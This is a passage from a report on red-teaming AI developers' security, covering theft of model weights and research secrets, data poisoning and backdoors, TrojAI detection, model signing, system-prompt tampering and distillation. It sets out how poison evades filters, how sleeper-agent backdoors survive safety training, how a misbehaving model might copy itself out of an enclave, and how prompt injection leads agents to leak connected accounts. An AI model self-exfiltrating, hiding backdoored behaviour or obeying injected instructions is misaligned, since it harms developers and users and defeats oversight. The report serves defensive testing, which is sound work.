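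Developers can't easily avoid the risk of attacks through software suppliers, because so much of their work rests on open-source code. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated these attacks as feasible even for amateurs, but thought that compromising hardware suppliers was much harder for the two lowest grades of attacker. A red team could put a harmless, marked package into a replica of the company's build system and see whether it reaches a machine that can read the weights. The useful measurements are how many checks the package passes and whether the company can find every machine that installed it.

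### Recruited and planted employees

RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. A red team can't blackmail an engineer, but it can give testers an employee's credentials (which SL3 requires) or ask a real employee to cooperate. This lets it measure fairly well how much damage a recruited employee could do. It is much harder to measure how many employees a foreign service could recruit.

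A recent case shows what the simpler tests might look for. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets. According to prosecutors, Ding copied material into a note-taking application on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as though Ding was there. Neither trick required a zero-day exploit. A red team could repeat both with harmless files and a few consenting employees, and see whether anyone notices the uploads or a badge scanned in California while its owner's laptop is elsewhere.

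RAND's SL4 measures include occasional tests of employees' integrity. A tester posing as a recruiter or consultant might approach some staff and ask for slightly more than they should share. The company would probably learn more from how many report the approach, and how soon, than from how many refuse. RAND cites a Defense Department finding that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking secrets.

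Even a perfect result wouldn't show that employees would report every real recruitment attempt. An engineer may report a clumsy offer from a stranger but say nothing about a friend of three years. States can spend years building such a friendship, which an exercise lasting a few months can't replicate.

A tester could also use an invented past to apply for a job, to see whether the background check catches it. This needs careful supervision, because a tester who gets the job will soon be working with colleagues who haven't agreed to take part. Ending the test at the job offer would avoid this and still answer most of the question.

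### Offices, data centres and hardware

Physical attacks can also be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it plugs into. At SL3, anyone walking from a public space to the machines that hold the weights must pass at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints. Guards sweep the premises often for intruders, perhaps every hour, and for unauthorised devices perhaps once a month. At SL4, people need further approval to enter alone or in pairs, and nobody may bring in a phone or laptop.

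These rules are easy to turn into tests. Testers can try to follow staff through a door, arrive as maintenance workers, or leave a marked, harmless device behind. The control group records which door stopped them, who challenged them, and how many days the device stayed. With monthly searches, a device could operate for almost a month even if the guards do everything right, so the exercise should also check whether network monitoring detects it sooner. The list also includes armed break-ins, which nuclear plants have long experience of rehearsing.

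A network cut off from the internet can still be attacked. RAND reports that Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, got in with help from hacked suppliers and a human agent. A red team testing an isolated network would examine the disks, replacement parts, software updates and people that still move in and out.

Hardware needs a different kind of test. Computers leak information through their power use, sound and radio emissions, and experts disagreed sharply about how much of this an attacker could exploit. They agreed far more about confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip decrypts the weights and nothing outside it can read them. But RAND found in 2024 that the versions available for AI chips didn't protect against physical attacks. Testing that protection may well destroy the chip, so testers should use spare chips in a laboratory.

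### How long it takes to copy a model

A frontier model's weights fill a very large file, which helps the defenders. RAND proposes that developers let approved researchers run whatever code they like on a server that holds the weights, but limit how much data can leave it. One example in the study allows 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 111 bytes a second. For a model of one terabyte, which is a billion kilobytes, the sum is:

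1,000,000,000 ÷ 400 = 2,500,000 hours, or about 285 years.

A thief with an unrestricted ten-gigabit connection could copy the same file in 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes.

The thief may not need the full terabyte. A model often works well after someone rounds each weight to four bits, and RAND warns that even a quarter of some models might provide dangerous abilities. If the company stores 16 bits per weight, rounding the weights and taking only a quarter of them would reduce the terabyte to a sixteenth, or 62.5 gigabytes. The table gives the time needed to copy each amount under different limits.

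| Limit on outgoing data | Whole file (1 terabyte) | Reduced copy (62.5 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| None, on a ten-gigabit connection | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 1 gigabyte a month for each of 50 accounts | 20 months | 5 to 6 weeks |
| 5 per cent of the file's size a year | 20 years | 15 months |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 18 years |

The row with 50 accounts should worry a developer. RAND offers its quota as workable for researchers, but also suggests keeping the total output below 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. One researcher using the full quota would already exceed that limit, taking out 1.2 per cent in a year, and fifty would take out 60 per cent. An attacker who had stolen all fifty logins could have a usable copy in under six weeks. A red team should therefore test the combined limit across accounts, since testing only one account could make the company look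 much safer than it is.

The limit of 5 per cent a year applies at SL4. It covers every connection out of the protected system. Engineers enforce it in hardware, for example with cables that can't carry more, so an attacker who takes over all the software still can't raise it.

Limiting the transfer rate gives the defenders more time. The amount stolen is the transfer rate multiplied by the time until they block the transfer. At 400 kilobytes an hour, an intruder who goes unnoticed for 30 days takes 288 megabytes, less than half of one per cent of even the reduced copy. On the unrestricted connection, the blue team has 13 minutes to notice the transfer, identify it and cut it off, and many companies would not have found the right person to call by then.

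A good exercise measures both numbers. The red team needs a dummy file of realistic size, because a small one could get out without reaching the limit. The control group can then compare the speed the team achieved with the speed the company believed possible.

But rate limits work badly for a public service. For a one-terabyte model, a limit of 5 per cent a year is 50 gigabytes, which allows roughly 400 tokens a second at about four bytes of text per token. Millions of customers would need far more. The company could run many separate installations, each with its own limit, but each would hold another copy of the weights to protect. RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic supports the first view for backups and research servers and the second for public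 services.

### Why research secrets are harder to protect

None of this helps much with secrets that fit in small files. At 400 kilobytes an hour, a 50-kilobyte design document would take under eight minutes to transfer, and a complete training system of 50,000 lines of code, at 40 bytes a line, would take about five hours.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a few properties that affect how easily what they call algorithmic insights can be stolen. Small and simple ideas are easier to steal than complicated ones. An idea that many engineers need can leak from more places. It may exist at once in code, slides for managers, chat messages and people's heads, so locking down one of these leaves the others open. Outsiders can also infer some ideas from how a finished model behaves. Valuable ideas aren't any easier to defend. For example, the transformer, the design behind almost all modern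 language models, is compact enough to explain in a conversation.

The study lists 44 routes to these secrets. Many are the same as for weights, but six are specific to research knowledge. The six include learning from former employees, getting people to reveal secrets in conversation, watching or listening from outside a building, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. These methods would help a little with stealing weights, but they may be all that someone needs to steal an idea.

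Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who put human spying at the top of their concerns and rated several simple routes as feasible for every grade of attacker, down to amateurs. These routes included exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former employees. The evidence is thinner than the five-point scale suggests, since it comes from 20 people and the scores were built from yes-or-no answers. But the findings fit later press reports that a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and read employees' discussions of AI designs, without getting into the systems where the company built its models.

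Internal AI tools have created a newer route for stealing secrets. A coding assistant that can read the company's whole codebase may answer an employee's question using files the employee isn't allowed to see. A red team can test this by asking the assistant about a project that the tester's account shouldn't have access to.

For a broader test, the control group could invent a plausible training technique, put it in a few restricted documents, and see whether the red team can describe it by the end of the exercise. The technique has to be harmless and fairly uninteresting, or a researcher who finds it may spend computing power trying it out. Detection is also harder to score than for weights, because copying a file usually leaves a record, while a conversation at a conference leaves none unless the employee reports it. The company would learn more from tracing how many people knew the secret,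 how many needed to, and which of them talked.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, giving each person access only to the part of the work they need. This can hinder research, because researchers get ideas from each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little disruption at the lower levels. At levels 4 and 5, they describe isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, and they think companies may need government help. They decline to say which ideas should be protected this way, because sharing many of them more widely could do more good than harm. A developer has to decide which ideas to protect before an exercise so that the red team knows what to try to steal.

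### The draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a draft list of requirements for SL5, RAND's highest security level. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. This first version therefore covers what takes years to arrange, mainly buildings, chips and staff vetting.

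The draft starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. Inside it are "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks for the machines that use the most sensitive models. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Each enclave must fit in one building. Couriers carry data that would take too long to send under the speed limit between buildings on encrypted disks, which would make the couriers worth attacking and might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

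The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold the most secret intelligence. They have no wireless devices and, with rare exceptions, no windows. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Shielded racks must weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion.

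An exercise could check a good deal of this:

- **Copying.** The draft adopts a NIST rule that requires regular attempts to get data out, though each organisation decides how often. A red team could try to move a dummy file out of an enclave by any means, including combinations of steps that the system permits individually.
- **Entry.** Testers can try to get two people through a mantrap on one pass, or to stay in a room alone. After an alarm, the guards have five minutes to respond if protected material is out in the open, and 15 if it is locked away.
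- **Chips.** The draft calls for the company to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. Testers can check that the chips reject unsigned code and that the host computer can't read their memory.
- **Shielding.** Engineers can measure radio emissions with instruments, with no need for anyone to play the attacker.

Other parts cannot be tested in an exercise. A few months of testing cannot show that the vetting would catch an agent whom a foreign service had prepared for years, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough. They require new checks every 13 months for staff with the most sensitive access, compared with the six months RAND suggests for SL3, but they add intensive monitoring. They also leave open whether any long-distance connection can withstand a top state attacker, even with two encryption devices from different makers. An agency might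 know the answer but might have reasons not to share it.

The draft also counts a misbehaving AI model as a possible insider that might try to copy itself out of the enclave, but it has no specific measures against this yet. The hardware limit would apply to a model as much as to a human thief.

Timing is a problem for any exercise based on the standard, because chip makers need years to add security features and rebuilding a data centre with thicker walls is expensive. A red team that waited for the finished building would find many flaws too late to fix. Attacking the plans, the first racks and a small replica of an enclave could do more good.

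### How well developers protect themselves now

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a government-backed expert review, found that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is only somewhat reassuring. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, and most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone finds them.

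RAND counts at least one definite case of a leading model's weights leaking permanently, Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and one debatable case, a model from the French company Mistral that appeared online in early 2024. Meta had shared its model with outside researchers. Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked a version with its weights rounded to take up less space. A rate limit has to account for such smaller copies. Neither leak required a break-in at the developer, so an exercise that covers only the developer itself would miss the route by which weights are most clearly known to have leaked.

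When developers describe their own security, they mostly state aims. Google DeepMind, for example, uses RAND's levels as targets in its safety framework. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said they included limits on outgoing data from the systems that hold its weights, which is the control in the copying example. The company designed the protections mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers. It excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target it, which are the attackers a national security exercise would imitate.

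Some developers also hire outside firms to simulate attacks on their systems. OpenAI said in March 2025 that the security firm SpecterOps was running continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. The announcement didn't include results, so readers can't tell from it whether SpecterOps reached the model weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already have many of the measures in the two lowest security levels, SL1 and SL2. The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 implies that none has reached the top level, SL5. The public has almost no evidence for placing developers between those points, so an outsider can't tell whether a developer is at SL2, SL3 or SL4.

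Companies' economic incentives are a reason to expect the lower end of that range. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that each extra layer of protection costs a company much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. A company that pays for SL4 also risks losing ground to a competitor that stops at SL3. The same paper recommends that governments share the cost or guarantee purchases, and argues that only a government has the powers that SL5 requires. If that is right, an agency's red team would find weaknesses that the developer could not afford to fix alone.

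## Testing for tampering with training data and training runs

Limits on outgoing data can slow a thief for years, but they do little against tampering, because the attacker has to get something into the company. Banerjee and Aarne use "sabotage" to mean making a model worse, for example less capable or more expensive to run, and "subversion" to mean making it serve the attacker.

Sabotage is usually easier to notice. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites a press report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, sabotaged model training by altering code. ByteDance sought $1.1 million in damages. Small losses, such as a training run made 2 per cent less effective, are harder to notice because the developer has no untouched copy of the run to compare it with.

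Evaluators can detect a general political slant by asking a model about sensitive topics many times, but removing it is difficult because nobody can easily trace it to particular documents among trillions of tokens. A backdoor is much harder to find because it stays inactive until its trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about "sophisticated secret loyalties", in which a model schemes for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. They thought current models weren't capable of this but that future ones might be. The same poisoning method might produce a crude backdoor in a less capable model and a secret loyalty in a more capable one, so a developer can't dismiss a route into its data just because the backdoors it allows today are crude.

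### Where an attacker could get in

| Entry point | Does the attacker need access inside the developer? | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Public web data | No | The developer may never collect the material, or may filter it out |
| Bought or labelled data | No, but they need access to a supplier or contractor | The developer may check what it receives |
| Post-training data | Usually, except for users' ratings | Access controls and staff vetting |
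| Data filters | Yes, to read or change them | Access controls, approval rules and tests of the filters |
| Stored checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training) | Yes | Signatures and comparison with other copies |

An attacker can get around a developer's own defences by going through its suppliers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often get post-training examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Large public datasets can also depend on many separate websites. Reese and colleagues describe research on how an attacker can buy a website's address after the owner lets it expire, then change the data it supplies. An attacker inside the company might poison the examples engineers use to train the filters, so that the filters never learn to recognise the real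 attack.

Material on the public web is easy to plant, but most of it never reaches a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text from public comment sections would. They took pages that a large web archive had already collected, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through data-cleaning software from an open model project. Only 3.4 per cent of pages had comments. The new text survived extraction from the page 71.9 per cent of the time, and 5.5 per cent of the pages then passed the filters:

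0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

The true figure is probably below 0.13 per cent, because moderators and login requirements would keep an attacker out of some comment sections. But 0.13 per cent is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large training set. Text in automated advertisements, by contrast, didn't reach the training data.

### How 250 documents can backdoor a model

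Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model, that would be an impractical amount of text. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger, and counted a 50-point rise in unpredictability as a successful attack.

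The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size passed 200 points with 250. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack needed no more poisoned documents to work on them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned a later stage of training. They taught a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how often the attack worked.

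A model that writes gibberish on command would be of limited use to an intelligence service. Souly and colleagues chose that behaviour because they could measure it straight after pre-training. They showed that a small, fixed number of documents can teach a large model a simple behaviour, but they did not show that 250 documents would be enough to produce the subtle bugs in Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 story.

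### How much poison a filter has to miss

Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document result to work out how good a filter would need to be. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 100 trillion tokens. They assume that poisoned documents are 1,150 tokens long and that the filter catches 99.9 per cent of them.

- Poison that must get through: 250 × 1,150 = 287,500 tokens
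- Poison the attacker must plant: 287,500 × 1,000 = about 287 million tokens
- Share of all the training data: 287 million ÷ 100 trillion = 0.00029 per cent

The attacker needs 250,000 documents, which is a lot for one person to write but not for a state that can generate them with software. If the filter catches only 99 per cent, the attacker needs 25,000. The documents in the experiment were longer, averaging 1,680 tokens. At that length, the 250,000 documents total 420 million tokens, or 0.00042 per cent of the data.

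The calculation leaves out the clean text that a filter discards by mistake. If the filter wrongly rejects 1 per cent of clean data, the developer loses a trillion tokens, or about 3,500 for every poisoned token. Developers could therefore have good commercial reasons to use a weaker filter.

It also gives every document the same one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, whereas a real filter may catch nearly all of the kinds of poison it recognises and almost none of the rest. An attacker who has read the filter code, like the operatives in the 2028 story, could write 250 documents that all pass, a thousandth of the material otherwise needed. That is a good reason for an exercise to make the filter code a separate target.

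The imagined model is almost 400 times larger than the largest one in the experiment, which covered only about a 20-fold range of sizes. The number of documents needed didn't rise over that range, and Banerjee and Aarne cite a separate study of 24 models in which larger ones picked up harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster. It is reasonable to expect the result to hold at larger sizes, but nobody has published a test anywhere near 5 trillion parameters.

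### Whether a backdoor survives post-training

The calculation also assumes that post-training leaves the backdoor in place, which Souly and colleagues didn't test. When they gave a model a different backdoor, which made it switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence on small models, from poisoned pretraining data to a working agent. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker.

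With a kind of trigger that could turn up naturally in a user's work, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts, compared with 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. A rarer trigger, which an attacker would have to put in front of the agent, worked on only 10.5 per cent of prompts with the largest model. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests of ability.

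Those results required far more than 250 poisoned documents. In this experiment, 0.1 per cent was 100 million tokens, or roughly half a million short documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rarer trigger, the success rate was 1.4 per cent. This figure is only rough, because it comes from a single training run and a run with 20 times as much poison scored lower.

Using the larger amount, 100 million poisoned tokens, raises Banerjee and Aarne's estimate about 350-fold. To get that many past a filter that catches 99.9 per cent, the attacker would have to plant 100 billion, or 0.1 per cent of the imagined model's training data. The true number could be far lower, because Hu and colleagues didn't look for the smallest amount that would work with the more effective trigger. But 250 documents is best read as the number needed for a simple backdoor, before post-training.

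Other experiments suggest that post-training can remove much of the effect of poisoned data. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over a rival, then fine-tuned them on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor in one stage of post-training. The next stage, in which the model learned from clean examples of better and worse answers, disabled it.

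Reese and colleagues summarise earlier work with contrary findings. In a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", safety training failed to remove deliberately planted backdoors. One kind of safety training even taught some models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the bad behaviour.

These studies used different behaviours, triggers and training methods, so they don't give a general survival rate for backdoors. Model size alone doesn't predict survival either, because the effect grew with size in Hu and colleagues' agents and shrank in Graf and colleagues' models. A developer that wants to know whether its post-training removes backdoors will have to test it on a model it has deliberately poisoned.

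### Poison that filters don't recognise

Some recent attacks suggest that a 99.9 per cent catch rate is optimistic. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created poisoned data that survived 11 data-level defences, including one in which another model rewrote every example. The attack worked even when the defenders knew exactly how the researchers had made the poison, and it could plant behaviour that appeared only after a password.

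Banerjee and Aarne also describe backdoors that a model learns by generalising, so neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour has to appear in the training data. They know of no method for detecting either kind of poison in a dataset. An exercise that tested only filters could therefore give a developer a perfect score and miss the attacks the developer has most reason to worry about. Draganov and colleagues recommend also examining the model's internals and auditing it after training.

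### Testing filters, logs, approvals and signatures

Filters are still worth testing and are the easiest of these defences to test. In the planted-sample test that Banerjee and Aarne suggest, someone adds known-bad samples to the incoming data, counts how many the filter catches, and removes the rest before training.

A filter that catches all 100 poisoned samples in a test could still be missing about 3 per cent of poisoned samples overall. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than one in a thousand, the company would need it to catch about 3,000 in a row, because 0.999^3,000 is roughly 0.05. The samples should also be varied and resemble what a real attacker would use.

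The people who run the filter shouldn't know which samples are planted. An insider who knew could make the filter catch those samples and let real poison through. A red team could weaken a replica of the filter in one narrow way and measure how long the planted samples take to reveal the change.

Change logs need a different test. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record every change to a dataset in a log that nobody can rewrite. They also want developers to record the source and date of each item and, for model-written text, which model wrote it. A red team could alter a few hundred records in a replica and ask the blue team to find which ones changed, when, and through whose account. The red team could then try to erase the evidence using an administrator's login. The control group might also announce that a supplier has been compromised and time how long the company takes to list every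 dataset and model that used the supplier's data.

Requiring two people to approve a change works better for software than for datasets. A reviewer can read a few lines of code, but a dataset change may affect millions of records, so the reviewer may simply trust the description. To test this, a red team can submit a harmless change that doesn't match its description and see whether the reviewer looks at the data. It should also send a request in an executive's name, with that executive's consent. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior leaders can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need.

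Developers usually protect checkpoints with a cryptographic signature, which stops matching if anyone alters the file. The red team can change a few numbers in a stored checkpoint from a replica training run and see whether the software still loads it. But a signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since it was signed. If someone poisoned the training data, the company will sign a poisoned model and every later signature check will pass.

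Tampering between checkpoints is much harder to detect. Banerjee and Aarne consider saving a record of the model at every step but expect storage to be a serious problem. In their 5-trillion-parameter example, the weights alone would fill 10 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so a run of 100,000 steps would need a million terabytes. They also suggest research into training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly. At present, two runs with the same data don't normally produce identical models, so a difference between them doesn't prove tampering.

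### Blind audits and the TrojAI programme

A developer also needs to know whether it could find a backdoor that got past these defences. In a blind audit, one team puts harmless backdoors into some copies of a model, and a second team tries to work out which copies were altered.

The US government has tested backdoor detection software on a large scale, though not with the biggest models. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started work on the TrojAI programme in 2019. University and company teams built software to detect backdoors, which the programme called trojans. NIST ran the software on secret sets of models, on machines with no internet connection. By the end of the programme, the testers had produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. These included image classifiers, malware detectors and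 language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

Reese and colleagues describe two main detection methods. Weight analysis checks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has similar ones to compare, but becomes much less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion reconstructs a possible trigger from the model's behaviour. It was arguably the most successful method in the competition, especially on larger models, but it takes much more computing power.

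False alarms were a persistent problem. Models can learn bad shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, without any attacker, and a detector may mistake one for a planted backdoor. Methods that worked on images also needed a lot of changes to work on language.

A detector's score on language models can depend heavily on the test. The testers measured the chance that a detector would rate a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On one set of 12 language models, whose triggers all worked more than 95 per cent of the time, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1. When researchers tried the same detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Weaker backdoors made less difference in an earlier round with smaller question-answering models,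 where they lowered the median score by less than 0.05.

An attacker may not need a reliable backdoor. If millions of engineers use a coding agent, a trigger that works one time in ten could still put bugs into a lot of software. A blind audit should therefore include unreliable backdoors as well as reliable ones.

The test should also include plenty of clean models. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. If half the models have backdoors, as in TrojAI, 95 per cent of its alarms are correct. If only one model in 100 has a backdoor, about one alarm in six is correct, and engineers may start to ignore them.

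A developer that correctly detects tampering still faces a difficult decision about what to do next. Reese and colleagues call complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because repairs can reduce the threat but can't guarantee a clean model. Their simple probes, which detect patterns in a model's internal activity, recognised active backdoors well. But the researchers had to train the probes on examples that contained the trigger, so this method can't find an unknown trigger.

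The programme also ran its detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks. This result is mildly reassuring, but the detectors could have missed some attacks, given their record on weak backdoors.

Unlike the TrojAI teams, who often had to judge a finished model without its training data, a developer can examine the data, compare earlier checkpoints and rerun parts of the training. An exercise could give auditors only the model's answers at first, then its weights, then its data and logs, and measure how much each kind of access helps. Banerjee and Aarne suggest giving the attackers full access and knowledge of the defences at first, then reducing both in later rounds. That would show roughly how strong the defences have to be before the blue team can stop the attack.

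In *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Miyazono argues that TrojAI worked on exactly the right problem but was too small and too distant from the leading developers. He proposes a $250 million pilot in which red teams attempt "benign but detectable" data poisoning and blue teams try to detect and prevent it.

### The difficulty of testing pre-training

Banerjee and Aarne admit that they don't know how to red-team poisoning during pre-training. The poison has to survive everything done to the model afterwards, so a fully realistic test would mean poisoning a real training run and examining the finished model. The developer would learn something useful if post-training removed the poison, but might have to restart the run if it didn't, which Banerjee and Aarne say would be "financially catastrophic".

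They therefore recommend attacking replicas, but they aren't confident that replicas are realistic enough. The results on model size conflict, so a backdoor that disappears from a small copy might survive in the full model, or the reverse.

A cheaper test would start with a copy of a partly trained model. Souly and colleagues did something similar when they took a public 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through its training, gave it poisoned data for 100 steps, and then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more. A developer could do this with a copy of its own model, put the copy through its normal post-training, and then delete it, all without affecting the real run.

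This would still use a lot of expensive computing power, and the result might depend on how the poisoned examples are added. Souly and colleagues compared three ways of mixing them into the training data. All three worked almost perfectly at first, but the backdoors faded at different rates during further training on clean data.

Using a harmless backdoor adds uncertainty. A control group might choose one that makes the model write a nonsense word, but post-training could remove that more easily than a habit of writing insecure code. Hu and colleagues planted a single fixed command and say it is still unknown whether a backdoor that tailors its bugs to each codebase, like the one in the 2028 story, would be as persistent.

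Publishing poisoned material on the open web also creates a problem, because any developer can collect it, including those that never agreed to the exercise. Graf and colleagues avoided this by altering stored copies of web pages. A red team could do the same, but it wouldn't learn whether the developer's software would have visited the real pages.

Miyazono proposes a more ambitious timetable, in which the red teams start poisoning training data on day 60 and demonstrate the results on released models by day 180. That leaves developers 120 days to collect the poisoned data, train on it and release a model, which is very little time for a new frontier model. The plan would also release a deliberately poisoned model to the public, so the government and the developer would need to be sure beforehand that the backdoor was harmless.

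## Testing release, the public service and internal use

An attacker who fails to poison a training run can try again when the developer releases the finished model. To release it, the developer copies very large files from a protected store to many servers, along with settings and a system prompt. A change to any of these could affect every customer. A red team can test this process as it would test stored checkpoints, by trying to get a replica of the service to accept a slightly altered copy of the model.

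### Checking that the released model is the approved one

The main defence is a checksum, which security engineers usually call a hash. An attacker who can replace a model can probably also replace a hash stored beside it, so the developer signs the hash with a secret key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) helped create a standard for doing this. NVIDIA explains that the signature covers a list of hashes, one for each file in the model, so replacing even one file makes the check fail. Google (2025) released software that lets users confirm they are running exactly the model its developer made.

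A signature is useless if nobody checks it. A Google engineer quoted by OpenSSF recommends signing a model after training and verifying it at every use, but verification takes time. Hashing a 100-gigabyte model on ordinary processors takes several minutes, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025). At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take at least half an hour, and an engineer trying to restart a failed service might well skip the check. To avoid much of this delay, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) built a system, described in *Sentry*, that checks signatures as the model loads into the AI chips' memory.

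A red team should try its altered model during both normal operation and an emergency restart. It should also try an old version that the company has withdrawn. That version has a genuine signature, so the server will accept it unless the server also checks which version is currently approved. The signing key is a target too, because anyone who can use it can make a swapped model look legitimate.

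Some changes to a model leave its weights untouched. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes a backdoor in the computational graph, the part of a model's files that specifies which calculations to perform and in what order. A hash of the weights alone would still match, so the paper recommends signing the graph as well.

Hidden instructions don't require any change to the model's files. In February 2025, an employee at xAI told the company's chatbot, Grok, to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A cofounder said the employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone to confirm it (Fortune, 2025). Three months later, someone made another unauthorised change at 3:15 a.m., according to a company statement reproduced by VentureBeat, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’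 Glitches* (2025) quoted xAI's admission that the change had bypassed its code review process.

Users spotted the first change in the prompt, and the second produced answers strange enough to make the news. An instruction that affected only a few customers could go unnoticed for much longer. A red team could try to add a harmless line to the prompt on a replica, first through an ordinary employee's account and then through an emergency account. The test should show whether software enforces the approval rule and how long the blue team takes to notice that the running prompt differs from the approved text. Publishing the prompts, as xAI decided to do after the second incident, helps only if the published text matches the prompt in use.

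### Customer data, live servers and connected accounts

A server that answers customers holds the model's weights in memory and processes customers' questions. If the red team gets into one, the control group will want to know whether the testers can reach the weights, the conversations or the passwords for other systems. To make this test safer, the control group can fill dummy customer accounts with invented conversations and ask the testers to find a marked one, so nobody has to read a real person's messages.

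Copies of the marked conversation may also exist in places with weaker protection, such as error logs, support tools and examples saved for later training. Testers can search for it in each of these places. They can also check whether one dummy customer can see another's data, and whether deleting the conversation removes the copies.

AI agents add targets because customers connect them to email, files and other services. To use those services, the agent needs a login or an access token, a piece of data that works like a temporary password. Someone who steals the token can get into the customer's mailbox without using the model.

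An attacker can also mislead the agent without stealing the token. In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model treats them as if they came from its user. Government testers have reported flaws in OpenAI's agent that exposed users' connected accounts. A red team could send a dummy customer an email containing an instruction to forward a marked document. It would record how often the agent complies, whether the system requests the customer's approval first, and whether the token gives access to more than the task needs.

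### Distillation through the public service

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival can do it with another company's model using only customer accounts and a lot of questions. The limits on outgoing data that protect a weights file don't help, because the company sells the answers.

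Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of sending over 16 million requests to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reported that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, involving 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

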